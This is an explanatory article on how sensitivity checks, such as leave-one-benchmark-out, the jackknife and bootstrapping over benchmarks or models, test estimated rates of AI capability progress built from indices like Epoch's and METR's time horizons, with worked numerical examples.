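# Leave-one-benchmark-out and resampling checks on estimates of AI progress

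## How many benchmarks become one rate of progress

People who study AI progress often combine results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models, into a single rate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts progress since September 2024 at 14 points a year on its capability index. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, found that the length of task AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Both figures depend on which models and benchmarks were included, and an analyst with a different set would have arrived at a somewhat different rate. Leave-one-benchmark-out and resampling checks estimate how different by repeating the whole analysis with part of the data removed or redrawn.

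### A table with mostly empty cells

The estimate starts from a table with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Here is a small extract from the scores Epoch AI publishes. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, OTIS Mock AIME contains practice questions for an American mathematics competition, and FrontierMath contains problems up to research level. "High" is a setting that lets the model reason longer before it answers.

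| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Feb 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini | Jul 2024 | 91% | 7% | – |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 82% | 3% | – |
| o3-mini (high) | Jan 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Aug 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

The gaps are typical. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the largest tables of this kind, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It contains 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, so roughly four cells in five are empty. Few people run old tests on new models, and they learn little from running the hardest new tests on old models.

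No single benchmark can measure a trend over several years. GPT-4 had already reached 92% on GSM8K in March 2023, so later models could improve on its score by at most eight percentage points, which is a ceiling effect. The mock AIME was too hard for models of that period. Llama 3.1-8B scored 3% and GPT-4 scored 1%, although GPT-4 was ahead on GSM8K and is about ten points higher on Epoch AI's index. When scores are this close to zero, a few lucky answers can reverse the order of two models. As Epoch AI explains, a benchmark separates models well only while their scores are in the middle of its range. Models pass through the middle quickly, and most benchmarks saturate within one to three years.

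Even in the middle of the range, percentage points are a poor unit of progress. Epoch AI estimates that WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) are equally difficult overall. Yet it expects a gain of ten index points to lift a model from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Measured in percentage points, progress would look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

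### Stitching benchmarks onto one scale

A capability index deals with these problems by giving each model one number, computed from its scores on many benchmarks. Ho and colleagues use this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here m stands for a model and b for a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope, α_b, which sets how steeply scores rise around that point. This slope is different from the trend slope, the estimated improvement per year, which the checks examine.

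For example, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4's expected score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or about 83%. GPT-5 at its high setting has a capability of 2.65, which gives an expected score of about 93%. Another gain of 1.05 units would add only about four more points. The two gains are equal on the index, but the second raises the score less because the curve flattens near 100%.

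C, D and α can't be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimate them. They start from neutral guesses, compute the formula's score for every filled cell, and use a standard least-squares routine to adjust all the values together until the squared errors, plus a small penalty on extreme values, are as small as possible. Since many sets of values would fit equally well, they fix WinoGrande's difficulty and slope, which sets the scale's zero and unit. That leaves 253 free numbers to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores for each.

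The method can compare models that never took the same test, provided that other models link the tests. In the extract above, LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no column in common, but GPT-4 links them because it has scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME. Such links can be weak. In the three columns that Epoch AI publishes together, only five models have scores on both of those tests, and none scored above 7% on the mock AIME. The full table has many other columns that can link models, and Ho and colleagues leave out any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Still, a comparison across several years may depend on a few scores, and removing one benchmark may remove some of them.

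The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the continuously updated version of this work. It uses the same formula with a different fitting method, and Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In June 2026 it drew on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI fits all the values jointly, so new scores can shift the estimate for a model whose own scores have not changed.

### Measuring capability in hours of human work

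The second construction takes difficulty from outside the AI results. Kwa and colleagues, most of them at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, collected 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take a skilled person anything from one second to around 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Each model then attempted each task about eight times. For each model they fitted a logistic curve, the same S-shape as before:

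probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is one half. Because of the logarithm, doubling a task's length from one minute to two counts as much as doubling it from one hour to two.

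Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 59 minutes. Its predicted success rate was 80% on tasks of about 15 minutes, which implies a β close to 1. With β equal to 1, the formula reduces to h / (h + t), so the predicted success rate on a four-hour task is 59 / (59 + 240), or about 20%.

A model with a two-hour time horizon may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The estimated horizon therefore depends heavily on which tasks are in the suite. METR also warns that measurements above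 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Removing data affects the two constructions differently. METR fits each model separately against fixed human times, so removing one model leaves the other models' horizons unchanged. The stitched index estimates difficulty from which models took which tests and how they scored, so any removal can shift the whole scale. The results still agree fairly well. In a linear fit, Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

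### From capability scores to a yearly rate

With one number per model, the last step is to plot the numbers against release dates and fit a line. Analysts usually restrict the fit to frontier models, those that beat every earlier model on the measure in use when they were released. Many other releases are small, cheap models that reveal little about the limit of what is possible. The slope is the rise of the line per year, and ordinary least squares computes it as

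slope = Σ (t − t̄)(C − C̄) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t is now the release date in years, C the capability, and a bar marks an average.

Five models from Ho and colleagues' estimates illustrate the calculation: GPT-4 (March 2023, capability 1.60), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024, 1.81), o1 (December 2024, 2.28), o3 (April 2025, 2.51) and GPT-5 (August 2025, 2.65). The formula gives a slope of 0.45 units a year. The standard error estimates how much that slope would typically vary if the points were scattered differently around the line. It equals the typical distance of the points from the line divided by the square root of Σ (t − t̄)², and here it is 0.09 units a year.

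A 95% confidence interval extends about 2 standard errors to either side of the slope for a large sample and 3.2 for five points, so the interval here runs from 0.16 to 0.74. If the assumptions of the fit hold, intervals constructed this way contain the true slope 95% of the time. Without GPT-4, the only model from 2023, the slope is 0.75, just above the top of the interval. A model at either end of the period strongly affects the slope. Five points are far too few for a serious estimate, but longer series have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

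The procedure for the time horizon is the same, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means steady doubling, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days from resampling their tasks and runs.

In the main fit of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which covers data from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). This is about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It would be roughly 13 points a year on the ECI scale, judging by the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on both scales, though the scales come from different fits.

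### What the interval takes for granted

Ho and colleagues do not state how they computed the interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Their intervals for the related trends in training compute use the standard error of a fitted line, so this one probably does too. Such an interval reflects the scatter of frontier models around the line. It does not include uncertainty in the capability scores, which are themselves estimates, or uncertainty from the choice of the 38 benchmarks.

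A second fit by the same researchers shows how much an interval of this kind can leave out. When they add the sparse data from before 2023, the slope falls to 0.42, with an interval of 0.37 to 0.46. Neither estimate lies inside the other's interval. Progress may have been slower in the earlier years, or the few early scores may be misleading, and we cannot tell which from the standard error of a straight line.

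The choice of benchmarks matters because capability is only approximately one number. If it were exactly one number, any reasonable set of tests would rank the models in much the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability would predict and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models fell short of the prediction and Gemini models exceeded it. More coding tests in the table would favour one developer's models and more image tests another's, so the frontier might consist of different models with different release dates. The count of benchmarks is also partly a matter of convention. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit without adding information.

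At least four things behind a published rate could have turned out differently, and each calls for its own check.

- The test questions are a sample of those that the makers of a benchmark could have written. A bootstrap over questions or tasks addresses this: it draws new sets with replacement from the original ones, repeats the analysis on each, and records how much the result varies. It needs results for individual questions, which are unavailable for many of the benchmarks in the stitched index.
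- The benchmarks are themselves a selection. Analysts can remove them one at a time (leave-one-benchmark-out), bootstrap over them, or refit on randomly chosen parts of the set, as Ho and colleagues did in an appendix with little change in the median slope.
- The models in the table depend on what developers released and what evaluators had the time and money to test. A bootstrap over models shows how far the slope depends on a few of them.
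- Repeated runs of the same model on the same task can end differently. Resampling the runs captures this variation, and METR's bootstrap does so together with the tasks and the groups of similar tasks they belong to.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as probably the most important source of uncertainty in individual models' time horizons, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. But an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor does not change the doubling time, so uncertainty about the horizons does not translate directly into uncertainty about the rate of progress.

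## Dropping one benchmark at a time

Leave-one-benchmark-out repeats the whole analysis once for each benchmark in the set, with that benchmark removed. For a capability index, every round has the same five steps:

1. Delete one benchmark's column from the table of scores.
2. Apply the coverage rule again, and drop any model that now has too few scores.
3. Refit all the remaining capabilities, difficulties and benchmark slopes together.
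4. Work out afresh which models were at the frontier when they came out.
5. Fit a line through those models and record the trend slope.

The analyst then restores the column and drops the next one. Doing this for each of the 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 38 trend slopes to compare with the original 0.55. Ho and colleagues report that one fit takes several seconds at most, so all 38 would take only minutes.

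Skipping step 2 or step 4 can change the answer. Epoch AI's *Methodology* currently requires a model to have at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the ECI. A model with exactly four such scores drops out when one of them comes from the deleted benchmark, so the new slope reflects the loss of both the model and the benchmark. An analyst can separate the two effects by running one more fit that keeps every benchmark and removes only those models.

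A very small shift in the estimates can also change which models are on the frontier. In the table that Epoch AI published with its frontier trend in September 2026, Claude 3 Opus counts as a frontier model because its score is 0.3 points above GPT-4's. An early version of GPT-4 Turbo misses the frontier by 0.2 points. The 90% intervals around these scores are more than five points wide, so almost any refit could reverse either result.

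### A worked example and the jackknife

As a simpler example, suppose six benchmarks each give a trend slope on a common scale, and the analyst reports the average, 0.70.

| Benchmark removed | Its own slope | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| F | 1.6 | 0.52 |

Removing any of the first five benchmarks changes the average by less than a tenth, but removing F lowers it by a quarter. The average of 0.70 doesn't show that five of the six benchmarks improved more slowly than that.

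The jackknife turns the last column into a standard error:

SE = √[ (n − 1)/n × Σ (s₍ᵢ₎ − s̄)² ]

Here n is the number of benchmarks, s₍ᵢ₎ is the estimate without benchmark i, and s̄ is the average of those estimates. The deviations from 0.70 are 0.06, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02 and −0.18. Their squares add up to 0.040, and benchmark F contributes 81% of that sum. Five sixths of the sum is 0.033, and the square root of that is 0.18.

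The jackknife multiplies the sum of squared deviations by (n − 1)/n, whereas an ordinary variance divides it by n − 1. The larger factor is needed because any two of the leave-one-out averages share four of their five benchmarks, so they lie much closer together than averages from two independent sets would. For a plain average, the jackknife gives exactly the textbook standard error.

The leave-one-out slopes range from 0.52 to 0.76, but the 95% confidence interval is almost four times as wide. With six benchmarks, it extends 2.6 standard errors to either side of the estimate, from 0.23 to 1.17. This difference in width becomes proportionally larger with more benchmarks. With ten copies of each benchmark, 60 in all, the leave-one-out slopes would range only from 0.68 to 0.71, while the 95% interval would run from 0.59 to 0.81. This is because the effect of removing one benchmark shrinks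 in proportion to 1/n, while the standard error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A narrow range therefore shows that the result doesn't depend heavily on any single benchmark, but not that a different set of benchmarks would have given a similar result.

The interval treats the benchmarks as independent draws from a larger population of possible tests, and its stated coverage is only approximate when one value is as extreme as F. The jackknife also works best for estimates that change smoothly as data are added or removed. Frontier membership changes abruptly, which is one reason to run a bootstrap over benchmarks as well.

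### What changes when benchmarks share one scale

In the example, removing F did not change the other five slopes. In a stitched index, removing one benchmark can change every estimate, because the benchmarks also link the models to each other.

Suppose that only two of 38 benchmarks, P and Q, have scores for both the models of 2023 and those of 2025. The newer models are ahead by 1.0 units on P and 1.4 on Q. If the fit weighs the two equally, the estimated gap is 1.2 units, or 0.6 a year. Dropping P raises the rate to 0.7 a year, and dropping Q lowers it to 0.5. Dropping one of the other 36 benchmarks may reorder models within a period but will hardly change the gap between the periods. A leave-one-out table could therefore show little change in the rate in 36 of its 38 rows, even though the estimate depends heavily on P and Q.

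If P were the only link, removing it would split the table into two parts with no model or benchmark in common. Adding any constant to all the capabilities and difficulties in one part would leave every predicted score unchanged, so the data would contain no information about progress from one period to the other. The software might still return a slope. In the least-squares fit of *A Rosetta Stone*, the small penalty on extreme values would determine the gap between the two parts. Epoch AI's current method places almost no restriction on capabilities in advance, so its intervals should become very wide, which would at least be a sign of the problem. Checking the links before each fit is safer. Ho and colleagues chart how many models have scores on both benchmarks in each pair, and repeating that count on the reduced table shows where it has split or nearly split.

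Dropping the anchor benchmark causes a different problem. *A Rosetta Stone* takes its zero and its unit from WinoGrande, so the round that removes WinoGrande needs another anchor, and its slope is then in another unit. When Ho and colleagues tried different anchors, the estimated capabilities and difficulties changed very little. Even so, a slope of 0.60 in one unit cannot be compared with a slope of 0.55 in another without a conversion.

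The ECI avoids relying on a single benchmark. Its fit first uses a raw scale on which the benchmark difficulties add up to zero and the benchmark slopes multiply to one. Both conditions depend on which benchmarks are included. Removing one of 41 benchmarks, with a slope four times the typical value, shrinks the raw scale by about 3% with nothing else changed. Raw trend slopes are therefore not comparable between refits that drop different benchmarks.

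Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the raw scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. As of December 2026, it still uses these original anchors, although its *FAQ* says it may revisit them. Neither anchor has any uncertainty on this scale, because Epoch AI converts each set of values drawn in its fit separately.

Both anchors are also frontier models. They came out 413 days apart, so the frontier rises by 20 points between those dates, or 17.7 points a year, whichever benchmark the analyst drops. The scores of the models in between can still change, and so can the trend before and after. But a leave-one-out table in ECI points would look stable between those dates partly because the scale fixes the scores at both ends.

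Dropping a benchmark can change the ECI gap between two models even when their underlying estimates stay the same. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, so the 20 ECI points between them would correspond to 0.84 units. GPT-4 is 0.21 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 5.0 points. If dropping a benchmark lowered GPT-5 to 2.55 and left the two older models unchanged, the 20 points would correspond to 0.74 units, and GPT-4 would be 5.7 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Progress from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would then seem faster, although only the estimate for GPT-5, which came out in 2025, had changed.

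The slope ratio, which divides the trend slope after a break date by the slope before it, is free of this problem. Suppose a refit replaces every capability C with kC + c. The shift c disappears when the slope formula subtracts the average, and the stretch k multiplies both slopes:

slope ratio = (k × slope after) / (k × slope before) = slope after / slope before

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose 6 points a year with non-reasoning models and then 14 points a year with reasoning models, a ratio of about 2.3. If Epoch AI had placed GPT-5 at 170, the rates would have been 12 and 28, but their ratio would have been the same. According to the FAQ, the absolute value of a slope means nothing, but a relative change in slope shows faster or slower progress.

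When comparing ratios across rounds, the analyst should keep the break date the same or report how far it moves. If the earlier slope is close to zero, small changes in it cause large swings in the ratio. The ratio cancels only a uniform stretch, so it will still change, as it should, when removing a benchmark changes one period relative to the other.

### Which benchmarks carry weight, and for which models

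A benchmark is sensitive to differences in capability only within a limited range, and the formula for expected scores shows how wide that range is.

Let p be a model's expected score on a benchmark with slope α. An extra point of capability raises the expected score by α × p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. Actual scores scatter around p, and Epoch AI assumes that the scatter is 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is the benchmark's typical scatter at 50%. Dividing the scatter by the gain per point shows how precisely one score locates a model:

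uncertainty in capability = 2σ / (α√(p(1 − p)))

WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The next table uses an illustrative σ of five percentage points for each.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Uncertainty from that score | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Uncertainty from that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
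| 125 | 16% | 3.4 points | 1% | 4.1 points |
| 145.4 | 50% | 2.5 points | 50% | 1.0 points |
| 165 | 83% | 3.3 points | 98% | 3.8 points |

A fit of this kind weights each score roughly by one over the square of its uncertainty. An ARC-AGI score therefore counts about seven times as much as a WeirdML score for a model near 145, but about three quarters as much for a model at 165. Removing ARC-AGI would mainly change the estimates for models that score between 20% and 80% on it, which are those rated from about 139 to 152. On Epoch AI's frontier, these run from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025.

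The effect on the trend depends on where such models fall in the period. The slope formula multiplies each model's capability by the distance between its date and the average date, so errors affect the slope most at the ends of the period and little near the middle. In a trend from September 2024 to June 2026, a benchmark that separates the 2026 models influences the slope more than its share of the table suggests, provided enough of those models have scores on it.

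New and very difficult benchmarks do not have this influence at first. Ho and colleagues point out that most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is flat, so the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. These benchmarks begin to affect the fit as better models reach the middle of the score range. A leave-one-out result therefore applies only to the table the analyst used, and a benchmark that made no difference in one year may drive the trend in the next.

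### Removing a whole group

Dropping one benchmark changes the estimate little if several similar ones remain. The table in *A Rosetta Stone* includes the mathematics tests GSM8K, MATH Level 5, the mock AIME and FrontierMath. If models improved unusually fast at mathematics, dropping any one of these tests would leave most of that effect in the index. The analyst has to remove all four together to see how much of the trend comes from mathematics. The same applies to tests from one developer, whose own models may be better prepared for them. OpenAI, for example, released both GSM8K and SWE-bench Verified.

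The jackknife can also be applied to groups of benchmarks. The analyst drops one group at a time and, if the groups are of equal size, sets n to the number of groups. Suppose the six benchmarks of the worked example form three pairs of similar tests, with slopes of 0.4 and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.6 and 1.6. The averages without each pair are 0.83, 0.78 and 0.50, and the standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.20. Three groups are too few for a reliable standard error, but the same method applies to larger sets.

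Removing ten benchmarks of any kind will shift the estimates and weaken the links between models, so a change after dropping a group doesn't by itself show that the group was special. The analyst should compare that change with the change after dropping the same number of benchmarks at random.

Ho and colleagues used such a comparison to look for signs that developers tune their models to well-known tests. From the benchmarks created since 2024, they took nine on which at least one of eight leading developers had reported a score and ten on which none had. They estimated every model's capability separately from each set, and the estimates were on average 0.12 units higher on the reported set, equal to about eleven weeks of progress at their main rate. They then divided the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each choice of anchor. Depending on the anchor, between 10% and 37% of the random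 divisions produced a difference at least as large (p-values of 0.10 to 0.37). This is no evidence of tuning, though with so few benchmarks the test could have missed a modest effect. The test also compares levels of capability at one time, and an analyst would have to compare trend slopes in the same way to learn whether the choice of group affects the rate.

Some groups are hard to remove without creating another problem. According to the FAQ, the ECI's older benchmarks rely on scores reported by developers, who may publish only their best results. Dropping all self-reported scores would address that concern, but it would also remove many of the links between 2023 models and later ones. If the slope then changed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was less bias or fewer links.

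Analysts can also do the reverse and keep only one group of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds one index from mathematics tests alone and another from WeirdML alone, and finds a speed-up in the mathematics index but not in the WeirdML index. The mathematics index is anchored to the same two models as the ECI, so the two indices agree at those models by construction. The "leave-one-out stability analysis" in Epoch's report removes single observations or blocks of days from a finished series and does not change the set of benchmarks.

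### Small sets with large effects

An analyst who removes groups chosen in advance will find only the dependencies they already suspect. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, instead use a method from econometrics to search for the small fraction of the data whose removal would change a result most. In a study of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 observations, they found that removing a single observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. In a study of public health insurance in Oregon, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated health effects. Other results survived the removal of 5% or even 10%.

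A standard error does not measure how much an estimate could change if a small share of the data were dropped. The standard error shrinks as a data set grows, but the change from dropping the most influential 1% of observations does not, because 1% of a larger data set is more observations. Broderick and colleagues show that this sensitivity depends on how large the estimated effect is relative to the noise in the data, and that it can be severe even when the statistical model is exactly right and there are no gross outliers.

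Trying every possible subset is usually out of the question. At one second per analysis, testing every way to remove four observations from 400 would take more than 33 years. The method therefore estimates the effect of each observation from a single fit, adds up the largest effects in one direction, and then repeats the analysis once without the chosen observations. The repeat proves that a change of at least that size is possible. For a trend line, the estimated effect of removing model i is

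change in slope ≈ −(tᵢ − t̄) × rᵢ / Σ(t − t̄)²

where rᵢ is the model's vertical distance from the line. A model has a large effect if it is both far from the average date and far from the line.

This shortcut works well for removing a tiny part of a large data set, but it can fail badly on a short series. In the five-model example from the previous section, the formula predicts that removing GPT-4 would raise the slope from 0.45 to 0.50, but refitting the line gives 0.75. GPT-4 is the only model from 2023, so it pulls the line close to itself. The resulting small distance from the line makes the formula underestimate GPT-4's effect.

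An analyst doesn't need a shortcut for benchmarks. A set of 38 contains 703 pairs, and at five seconds per fit, testing them all would take about an hour. Testing all 8,436 sets of three would take about twelve hours. The 1% threshold is too small to use for benchmarks, because one benchmark out of 38 is already 2.6% of the set. It makes more sense for individual scores, because 1% of the table in *A Rosetta Stone* is 13 scores.

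The check should also drop benchmarks in pairs, because two influential benchmarks can mask each other's effect. If we add a seventh benchmark, G, to the worked example, with the same slope as F (1.6), the average rises to 0.83. Removing F or G alone lowers it by 0.13, to 0.70. Removing both lowers it by 0.31, to 0.52, which is more than the 0.26 we get by adding the two separate effects. The discrepancy can be far larger in a stitched index. If F and G are the only benchmarks that link old and new models, and they give similar estimates of the gap between those models, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both leaves the gap undetermined.

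Two influential observations can hide each other's effect, which statisticians call masking. In *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested several search methods on fitted lines and found that methods which add up the effects of dropping single observations can miss such cases. The only method that passed all their tests removes the most influential observation, refits, and repeats. Even this method could fail when two interchangeable benchmarks link old and new models, because neither looks influential while the other remains. Dropping each possible pair in turn would find them.

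Worst-case removal has already shown that some AI rankings are fragile. Chatbot Arena ranks models from users' votes on which of two answers is better. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing two votes, 0.003% of the data, was enough to change which model came first. The paper confirmed each reversal by recomputing the ranking, but its search may miss others. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, were much less sensitive to such removals.

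Rates of progress may be less sensitive to dropping a benchmark than rankings are. Two models at the top of a ranking may have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change can reverse their order, whereas a trend slope depends on score differences that have built up over years. Choosing frontier models is more like ranking, because a fraction of a point can determine which models enter the fit.

### Predicting a benchmark is a different test

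"Leave-one-benchmark-out" has another meaning in machine learning, where an analyst hides one benchmark and tries to predict its scores from the others. This tests whether the hidden benchmark contains anything that the rest do not. The sensitivity check described so far measures how much the overall rate changes when one benchmark is dropped.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a prediction test of this kind on scores from the 6 July 2026 public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The test used 12 benchmarks and the 96 model configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) scored on all of them. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require tools. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and predicted its scores in two ways, from a single index (the average of the other eleven scores) and from three factors computed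 from the same eleven.

With ridge regression, a linear method that guards against overfitting, the three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than the single index did. Their mean squared error was 0.037 lower, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of one. The factors explained 81% of the variation in those scores, compared with 77% for the single index. With methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well, the single index predicted better.

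The finding supports the view that a single number captures most, but not all, of capability. It leaves open whether the four work-related benchmarks contain information that the other benchmarks lack, because whenever Zhu hid one of the four, the other three remained among the predictors. Withholding all four at once would have been a harder test, and Zhu notes that the study did not run it.

Zhu predicts individual scores from a single snapshot, so the design does not test a time trend. The study also rescales every benchmark to the same average and spread, which removes differences in how quickly models improved on each one. Suppose scores on benchmark F in the worked example rose in perfect step with the other five, but about three times as fast. After rescaling, the other five would predict F's scores without error, yet dropping F would still lower the average slope from 0.70 to 0.52.

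Predictions may succeed partly because of the trend. Newer models tend to do better on every benchmark, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in the leading factor in Zhu's data. If all benchmark scores rise over time, one would expect good predictions across benchmarks whatever the rate of increase.

Zhu also cites a result from another Zhu study, which builds a price index for AI services and uses benchmark scores to adjust for quality. Removing the benchmarks that the study flags for contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, barely changes the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But it moves the index by 0.49 log points a year, equal to a factor of 1.6 in the annual change. Two sets of benchmarks can therefore produce nearly identical rankings but substantially different estimates of the pace of change.

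## Bootstrapping over benchmarks, over models, or over both

A bootstrap changes much more of the data at once than leave-one-benchmark-out does. To bootstrap over the 38 benchmarks of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an analyst draws 38 times from the list with replacement, so some benchmarks appear more than once in the resample and others not at all. A typical resample contains about 24 different benchmarks. The analyst then repeats the rest of the analysis on the resample. After a thousand or more resamples, the standard deviation of the trend slopes serves as the standard error, and the middle 95% of the slopes gives an interval.

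The same procedure works with models, with test questions or with single scores, and the choice between them decides what the interval means.

### Another suite, or other releases

A bootstrap over benchmarks estimates how much the trend slope would vary if the same models were tested on another suite of the same kind. A bootstrap over models keeps the benchmarks fixed and estimates how much the slope would vary if developers had released different models in the same period.

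Resampling models can give a very different bootstrap interval from resampling benchmarks. Suppose the models lie exactly on a straight line on every benchmark, but the slope differs widely between benchmarks. Resampling the models always gives the same slope estimate, so the standard error is zero, while resampling the benchmarks gives a wide range of estimates. Now suppose all the benchmarks agree exactly about every model, but the models are scattered around the trend. Resampling the benchmarks then changes nothing, and all the uncertainty comes from the models. Readers therefore can't interpret a bootstrap interval without knowing whether the analyst resampled models, benchmarks or both.

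An obvious objection to bootstrapping over benchmarks is that nobody drew them at random, and no list of all possible benchmarks exists to draw them from. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it added a set of older ones to widen the range of difficulty. It leaves out tests scored by head-to-head comparison, such as WebDev Arena, because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

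One response is to claim only progress on these particular benchmarks. Their selection then adds no uncertainty, and a bootstrap over models is enough. But people who quote a rate of AI progress rarely mean progress on one particular list of tests. For the wider claim, a bootstrap over benchmarks gives a band that depends on two conditions. If another suite were chosen in the same way, and its benchmarks differed from each other about as much as these do, its slope would probably fall within a band of about this width. The band also describes how much results differ across the benchmarks, adjusted for how many there are.

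The bootstrap band doesn't account for a bias that all the benchmarks share. Evaluators tend to stop running a benchmark once models have saturated it, and they have little reason to keep running one on which every model scores zero. The remaining benchmarks may be those on which models were improving fastest. If this selection added 0.1 to every slope, the average slope would be 0.1 too high, but the band's width would not change.

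An ordinary bootstrap may give too wide a band when a curator has deliberately chosen varied benchmarks. A curator who always includes some mathematics, coding and image tests will never produce a suite with no coding, but the bootstrap sometimes will. The analyst can avoid this by resampling within each category. The narrower band then describes only other tests from the same categories. To learn what would happen with other categories, the analyst has to resample whole categories, and there are usually too few to do this well.

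The models aren't a random sample either. For a frontier trend, the table may contain every important release of the period, so "other releases" has to mean the models developers might have released if some training runs had gone better or worse, or if the release dates had been different.

### The variance of an average slope

A simple statistical model shows how these sources of uncertainty add up. Suppose all the benchmarks are on a common scale and every model has a score on every benchmark:

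score(m, b) = a_b + β_b × t_m + u_m + e(m, b)

Here a_b is the starting level of benchmark b, β_b is its trend slope, and t_m is the release date of model m. u_m is how far model m lies above or below the trend on all benchmarks alike. e(m, b) is the remainder, which combines model m's unusual strength or weakness on benchmark b with random variation between runs.

The analyst fits a line to each benchmark and averages the slopes. The variance of this average is

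variance = s_β²/B + s_u²/S + s_e²/(B × S)

B is the number of benchmarks. S is Σ(t − t̄)², the sum of the squared differences between the release dates and their average. s_β² is the variance of the benchmarks' true slopes, and s_u and s_e are the standard deviations of u and e.

The formula follows from the slope on a single benchmark, which equals β_b + Σ(t − t̄)u/S + Σ(t − t̄)e/S. The value of β_b varies across benchmarks, so averaging over B benchmarks divides its variance by B. All the benchmarks test the same models, so the u term is identical for each and averaging doesn't reduce it. The values of e vary across both models and benchmarks, so adding more of either reduces their contribution.

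As an example, take six benchmarks with s_β² = 0.2, which is the variance of the six slopes in the previous section's worked example if we ignore the small contribution from noise. Let s_u = 0.3 and s_e = 0.4, and let 12 models be evenly spread over three years, which makes S about 10.6.

| Source of variation | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with different true slopes | 0.2 / 6 | 0.0333 | 75% |
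| Models above or below the trend | 0.09 / 10.6 | 0.0085 | 19% |
| Strengths and luck on single benchmarks | 0.16 / (6 × 10.6) | 0.0025 | 6% |

The total variance is 0.0443, which gives a standard error of 0.21. A bootstrap over benchmarks captures only the variance in the first and last rows of the table, so its standard error is about 0.19. A bootstrap over models captures only the variance in the last two rows, so its standard error is about 0.10.

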